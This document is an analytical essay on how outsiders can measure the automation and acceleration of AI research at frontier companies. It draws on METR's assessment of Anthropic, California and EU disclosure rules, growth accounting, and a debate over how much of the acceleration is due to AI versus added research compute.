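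METR's review of an Anthropic risk report suggests how much such access adds. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey, which was weak evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. According to METR, the report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. A reader without METR's access could have noticed the weak argument but couldn't have examined that evidence.

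METR had closer access later in the year, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It also kept the right to say when a finding depended on redacted material, so readers know which findings they have to take on trust. Chan and Huamani report that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to criticise it, and having several organisations do the job would reduce that risk.

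### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the largest models and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send that office summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Automated research could well appear in those summaries, but the law doesn't require a company to state how many researchers it employs, how it divides its compute or how much of its research AI does.

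The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that probably would not cover an inflated count of agent-workdays in a blog post. From 2027, California must publish an annual summary of incidents that combines companies' reports without naming the companies. The legislature could extend this system of industry-wide disclosure to compute or research spending.

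The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with individual models that companies put on the European market. Developers must document how much compute they used to train a model and give the figure to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A training total doesn't show how much compute went to experiments or to agents that helped with the research, so it can't be used to detect a shift towards internal inference.

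OpenAI wants the law to go further, and says that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward" recursive self-improvement. A US accounting standard meant to protect investors may produce one of the missing figures sooner. For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, it requires listed companies to show how much employee pay is included in each main expense line of their annual accounts. If Anthropic reports research and development as a separate line, its accounts for 2027 should show what share of that spending goes to pay. The rest would still combine compute with data and other costs.

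## Reading the indicators together

If every company published all of these figures each quarter, using the same definitions, outsiders could look for patterns across several indicators. A rise in capital share has many possible causes, but few of them would also raise agents' share of compute and reduce the number of researchers. Hypothetical companies are a good way to test whether such a pattern is unique to automation, because we know from the start which of them have automated their research.

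### Six companies with the same starting point

Six companies each start the year with 300 researchers, who cost $1 million apiece. Each company also spends $680 million on experiments and training and $20 million on running agents, for a total research budget of $1 billion.

Three of them automate nothing new. One doubles its staff, experiments and agents after investors double its budget. Another spends an extra $700 million on one very large training run. The third pays twice as much for the same chips because the price of compute has doubled.

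At the other three companies, agents do much more of the work. In the company with strong augmentation, they make every researcher three times as productive. It keeps all 300 researchers, runs three times as many experiments and spends $300 million on agents. The company that replaces researchers has equally good agents but chooses to do no more research than before. It keeps 100 researchers, spends $100 million on agents and runs the same experiments as before. At the company with near-full automation, agents do almost all of the research, and total research output triples. Its 300 researchers stay on to supervise, and it spends as much on agents and experiments as the company with strong augmentation.

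| Company | Researchers | Spread of performance | Agents' share of research compute | Capital share | Agents' share of agents plus pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | | 3% | 70% | 6% |
| Plain growth | Up, 600 | Same | Same, 3% | Same, 70% | Same, 6% |
| Very large training run | Same, 300 | Same | Down, 1% | Up, 82% | Same, 6% |
| Rise in compute prices | Same, 300 | Same | Same, 3% | Up, 82% | Up, 12% |
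| Strong augmentation | Same, 300 | Probably wider | Up, 13% | Up, 89% | Up, 50% |
| Replacement of researchers | Down, 100 | Depends on who leaves | Up, 13% | Up, 89% | Up, 50% |
| Near-full automation, staff kept | Same, 300 | Narrower if everyone gets equal agents | Up, 13% | Up, 89% | Up, 50% |

Headcount and capital share, the two figures an outsider is most likely to get, are together a poor guide to how much research a company has automated. Four of the six companies have the same number of researchers as before and a higher capital share, but two of those four have automated nothing and one has automated nearly everything.

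Adding agents' share of research compute helps a lot, because it rises only in the three companies where agents do more work. Together, the indicators can show fairly reliably that agents have taken on more work, as long as companies classify their compute the same way.

### Pairs that stay indistinguishable

The company with the very large training run and the one facing higher prices have the same headcount and capital share. Their agents' shares of compute differ by a few percentage points, but a small change in what counts as internal inference could produce the same difference. Chip-hours double at the first company and don't change at the second, which makes the two easy to tell apart.

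Strong augmentation and replacement produce identical spending shares, and only headcount distinguishes them. If investors then triple the budget of the company that replaced its researchers, it goes back to 300 people and matches the augmented company in every column. No other figure about the present could separate the two companies, because they now differ only in their history. They wanted different amounts of research, so the useful extra figure is how much each had finished before the budget grew. That amount had tripled at the augmented company and stayed level at the other.

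Dividing headcount by the research budget removes the effect of growth. But if pay per researcher is constant, the ratio is proportional to labour's share of spending, which capital share already gives.

Strong augmentation and near-full automation are the hardest pair to tell apart, and the most important. A company with strong augmentation would stop without its researchers, while a nearly automated one could dismiss them all, yet their accounts are the same. The spread of performance among researchers might differ, but no company publishes it, and managers could reverse the difference by giving some people more agents. Hours of human work per finished project is otherwise one of the better measures, but it would fall by two thirds at both companies, because both employ 300 people full-time and finish three times as much research as before.

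These indicators don't show what happens when people are away. Over a two-week holiday, agents at the augmented company would finish their current jobs and wait for instructions, while agents at the nearly automated company would keep choosing, designing and starting new experiments. Each company could check this in its own logs. It could also record how often supervisors change an agent's decision, though a low rate could just mean that supervisors have stopped looking closely.

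Real companies fit more than one row of the table. In 2026, Anthropic hired rapidly, paid extra for short-term compute and gave more work to agents. Interpreting such figures requires knowing how much each change contributed as well as its direction.

### Growth accounting

Economists use *growth accounting* to divide the growth of a total among its causes. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They combine researchers, experiment compute and inference compute used for research into a single quantity, research effort, which grows at the rate

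g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

Here *g* stands for growth and *S* for an input's share of research spending. The inputs are researchers (*L*), experiment compute (*E*) and inference compute for research (*K*). The shares serve as weights because a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its usefulness.

Growth is easiest to count in doublings when inputs increase many times over. For example, a hypothetical company might double its researchers in a year, quadruple its experiment compute and use 32 times as much inference.

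| Input | Share of spending | Growth | Doublings | Contribution to research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 30% | 2-fold | 1 | 0.3 doublings |
| Experiment compute | 60% | 4-fold | 2 | 1.2 doublings |
| Inference for research | 10% | 32-fold | 5 | 0.5 doublings |
| Research effort | 100% | 4-fold | | 2.0 doublings |

Agents account for a quarter of the growth in research effort. If the company had not increased its inference, research effort would have grown 2.8-fold instead of fourfold.

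The result depends heavily on inference's share of spending, which changes quickly when agents are spreading. Suppose that inference starts the year at 1% of spending, people at 30% and experiments at 69%. If prices stay constant, the same growth takes inference to about 9% by the end of the year. The agents then contribute 0.05 doublings if we use the starting share and 0.43 if we use the final one. Economists usually average the two shares, but with such rapid growth, monthly figures would be better.

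Growth accounting can also start from total spending. The growth rate of research effort equals the growth rate of spending minus the growth rate of input prices. At the imaginary company whose compute doubled in price, spending rose by 70% entirely because of higher prices, so research effort didn't grow. The company with the very large training run also shows no growth in research effort, because Cunningham and colleagues treat training compute as a separate input that raises a model's capability directly.

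The formula counts how much inference a company buys, but a better model can do more research with the same amount of computing. None of the three terms includes this increase in research effort.

Comparing research effort with results is harder still. Cunningham and colleagues measure results by *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing. They divide its growth by the growth in research effort to get the return to research. Published estimates of efficiency growth for the whole development process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort doubles twice, as in the example, the return would be 0.9 at the low estimate and 1.7 at the high one.

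Cunningham and colleagues name the data that they would need to do this properly:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, without which recent growth in algorithmic efficiency is uncertain
- the number of researchers, separately from engineers and by seniority
- spending on experiment compute and on inference for research, over time and by area
- total research spending each year, with a price index made for the purpose, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't
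- the share of technical advances that AI produced.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has come closer than most outsiders to having such data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

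The public evidence for the speed of progress comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

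Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because the figures understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explains the whole gap, the estimate of the earlier rate was about a quarter too low, and much of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only released models could explain the data by a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so an outsider who tracked only public releases would have underestimated the acceleration.

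The result also surprised people one might expect to welcome it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflected METR's expectations, though the benchmarks could still mislead a sceptic.

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa reports that Anthropic, in the private version of its August risk report, put the speed-up just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought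 they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How METR arrived at 80%

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a subjective estimate that it calls substantially uncertain. METR ruled out some other explanations with internal data, asked staff about others, and judged how much of the acceleration was left for AI to explain. It did not use a formula like the one in growth accounting.

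It was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

The interviews suggest how AI could have had this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI.

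Hiring at the usual pace helps sustain progress, but it can't explain why progress sped up. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's 2.7-fold growth in the latest year is within that range, so hiring could explain the speedup only if the company hired researchers unusually quickly or hired unusually good ones.

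METR also looked at informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, respondents felt that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right, since faster coding doesn't shorten the wait for chips.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking much of this. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress is one of the main quantities growth accounting needs, so outsiders can't repeat the attribution with METR's data. The public has benchmark trends, which are evidence about the speed of progress, but very little evidence about its causes.

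Publishing the redacted evidence in full might not have settled the matter either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but a company could give the same reason for withholding almost any useful fact about its research.

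Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. This was a loss because compute allocation is one of the indicators that evaluators inside a company are best placed to verify. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

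### Tadepalli's objection

Three weeks later, Karthik Tadepalli argued that METR had given AI too much credit. If Anthropic expanded its research compute to keep up with its more productive researchers, some of the faster progress is due to that compute. Tadepalli puts AI's own share below half.

The calculation uses the formula labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, which Greenblatt proposed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt was examining a claim that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive. This would mean that AI helped the company as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely.

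In this formula, an extra unit of compute adds 0.45 × (labour / compute)^0.55 to progress. If AI triples what researchers get done, that unit adds 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times as much. Each further unit helps a little less, so the company buys more compute until the last unit is worth only its price, which happens once compute has also tripled.

If AI multiplies research labour by *K* and the company multiplies its compute by *K*, progress becomes *K* times as fast, because K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. The causes of the other 20% are still unknown.

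METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer the objection, because a company can run many more experiments without enlarging its final training runs any faster than before. METR also found no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the following year, but Tadepalli reads this as a sign that Anthropic can buy more compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument.

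METR's central estimate of 1.9 illustrates the difference. If the causes' effects multiply, AI's 80% share corresponds to a factor of 1.67 and the remaining causes to a factor of 1.14. The table shows what each view then requires.

| | Research compute stayed on its old trend | Research compute grew in step with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher uplift needed | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Speed-up from more productive researchers | 1.67 | 1.33 |
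| Speed-up from added research compute | None | 1.26 |
| Speed-up from other causes | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1.9 |

An independent figure for researcher uplift could therefore help settle the dispute. Thomas Kwa's central estimate in METR's July note was about 2.5, which closely fits METR's attribution. But if much of the new code has little value, the uplift could be closer to 1.6, which fits Tadepalli's attribution. If the uplift was 2.5 and compute also kept pace, total progress would have been about 2.8 times as fast, at the top of METR's interval. The twelvefold gain from the Slack polls fits neither view, since it would make progress almost four times as fast even without more compute.

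### What the objection depends on

Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic could increase its budget. Under a Cobb-Douglas function like this one, a company with a fixed budget doesn't change its spending on labour or compute when research labour gets cheaper, as in the thirty-researcher example. It buys more compute only if it can raise its budget whenever more research is worth paying for. This assumption is reasonable for Anthropic, whose total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year (You). But that total includes the compute used to serve customers, and it was growing quickly long before agents did much research. Tadepalli's argument requires research compute to have risen above its earlier trend, and no public figure shows whether it did.

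The interview evidence is ambiguous. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher as being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. Tadepalli takes such remarks as evidence that labour and compute are complements, which would strengthen the case. But researchers would also be short of compute if their company had not bought enough of it.

### Costlier compute, slow reallocation and shared credit

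Tadepalli concedes that the cost of additional compute probably rises as a company uses more, because Anthropic has to buy more chips in a tight market or take them away from training and customers. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI would get 80% of the credit only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. But solving the formula for smaller increases shows that AI's share of the credit rises quickly at first.

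| Rise in the cost of an extra unit, per doubling of compute | AI's share of the joint effect of AI and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 1.4-fold | 70% | 56% |
| 2-fold | 77% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 81% | 64% |

AI's share of the whole acceleration passes 50% once each doubling raises the cost of an extra unit by about 15%. The high price Anthropic paid for short-term compute makes an increase of that size plausible. Tadepalli's claim that AI deserves less than half of the credit is therefore fragile, at least with these exponents. If labour and compute are complements, more of the credit goes to compute, and AI's share of the joint effect stays below 75% even if the cost of an extra unit quadruples with each doubling.

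Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute into research. Barlark reports that AI would get 80% of the joint credit only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company that thinks about compute constantly. Pre-training plans and chip contracts take months to change, but a company can shift chips between experiments much faster, as OpenAI did within a week in August.

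METR's figure would also hold if labour mattered far more than compute, with exponents nearer 0.9 and 0.1, but spending patterns suggest that compute matters more. If companies spend on each input in proportion to its usefulness, and labour makes up 30% of the budget, labour's exponent should be about 0.3. AI's share of the acceleration would then fall to 24%. Counting agents' inference as labour would raise the exponent somewhat, but probably not to 0.9.

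METR may have counted the added compute as an effect of AI, which would best reconcile the two sides. Tadepalli suggests this as a charitable reading, since the extra compute became worth buying only once AI had made ideas easy to try. If AI had never improved, Anthropic would have had neither the uplift nor the reason to buy the compute, and progress would have been only 1.14 times as fast as before, so AI would get credit for the full 80%. But if the comparison is with an Anthropic that kept its AI and held research compute to the old trend, progress would still have been about 1.5 times as fast, and compute would get a good part of the credit.

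Both comparisons are legitimate, but a regulator needs to know which one METR had in mind. Barlark notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed limits on research and training compute. By Tadepalli's figures, holding research compute to its old trend would have reduced the speed-up from 1.9 to 1.5. If research compute never left that trend, the limit would have had no effect.

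### Is research automated, and is it faster?

The dispute over how much credit AI deserves is about why progress sped up. Tadepalli and METR could agree on how much of Anthropic's research AI does and still disagree about the 80% and 44% figures, because the same agents produce more progress when a company lets them run more experiments.

Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while people remained essential. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life". By contrast, the imaginary company that replaced two thirds of its researchers had far more automation but no faster progress. According to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, automation and the speed of progress can differ because the fraction of work done by AI doesn't reflect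 how AI changes which work a company takes on.

Evidence about whether AI research is automated can therefore be nearly useless for measuring how much AI has sped up progress, and vice versa. To answer the first question, an outsider needs to know what agents do and whether the research would continue without people. A capability index can't show this, however fast it rises. For the second question, the most useful addition would be a monthly record of research chip-hours, separate from final training runs and going back to before coding agents. It would show whether research compute departed from its earlier trend, information missing from both METR's public report and Tadepalli's objection.

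Faster progress also isn't necessarily self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI to keep accelerating with no further growth in human labour or training compute, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising. Over ten points, 9% compounds to about a 2.4-fold increase in research productivity, compared with the fourfold increase needed for self-sustaining acceleration.
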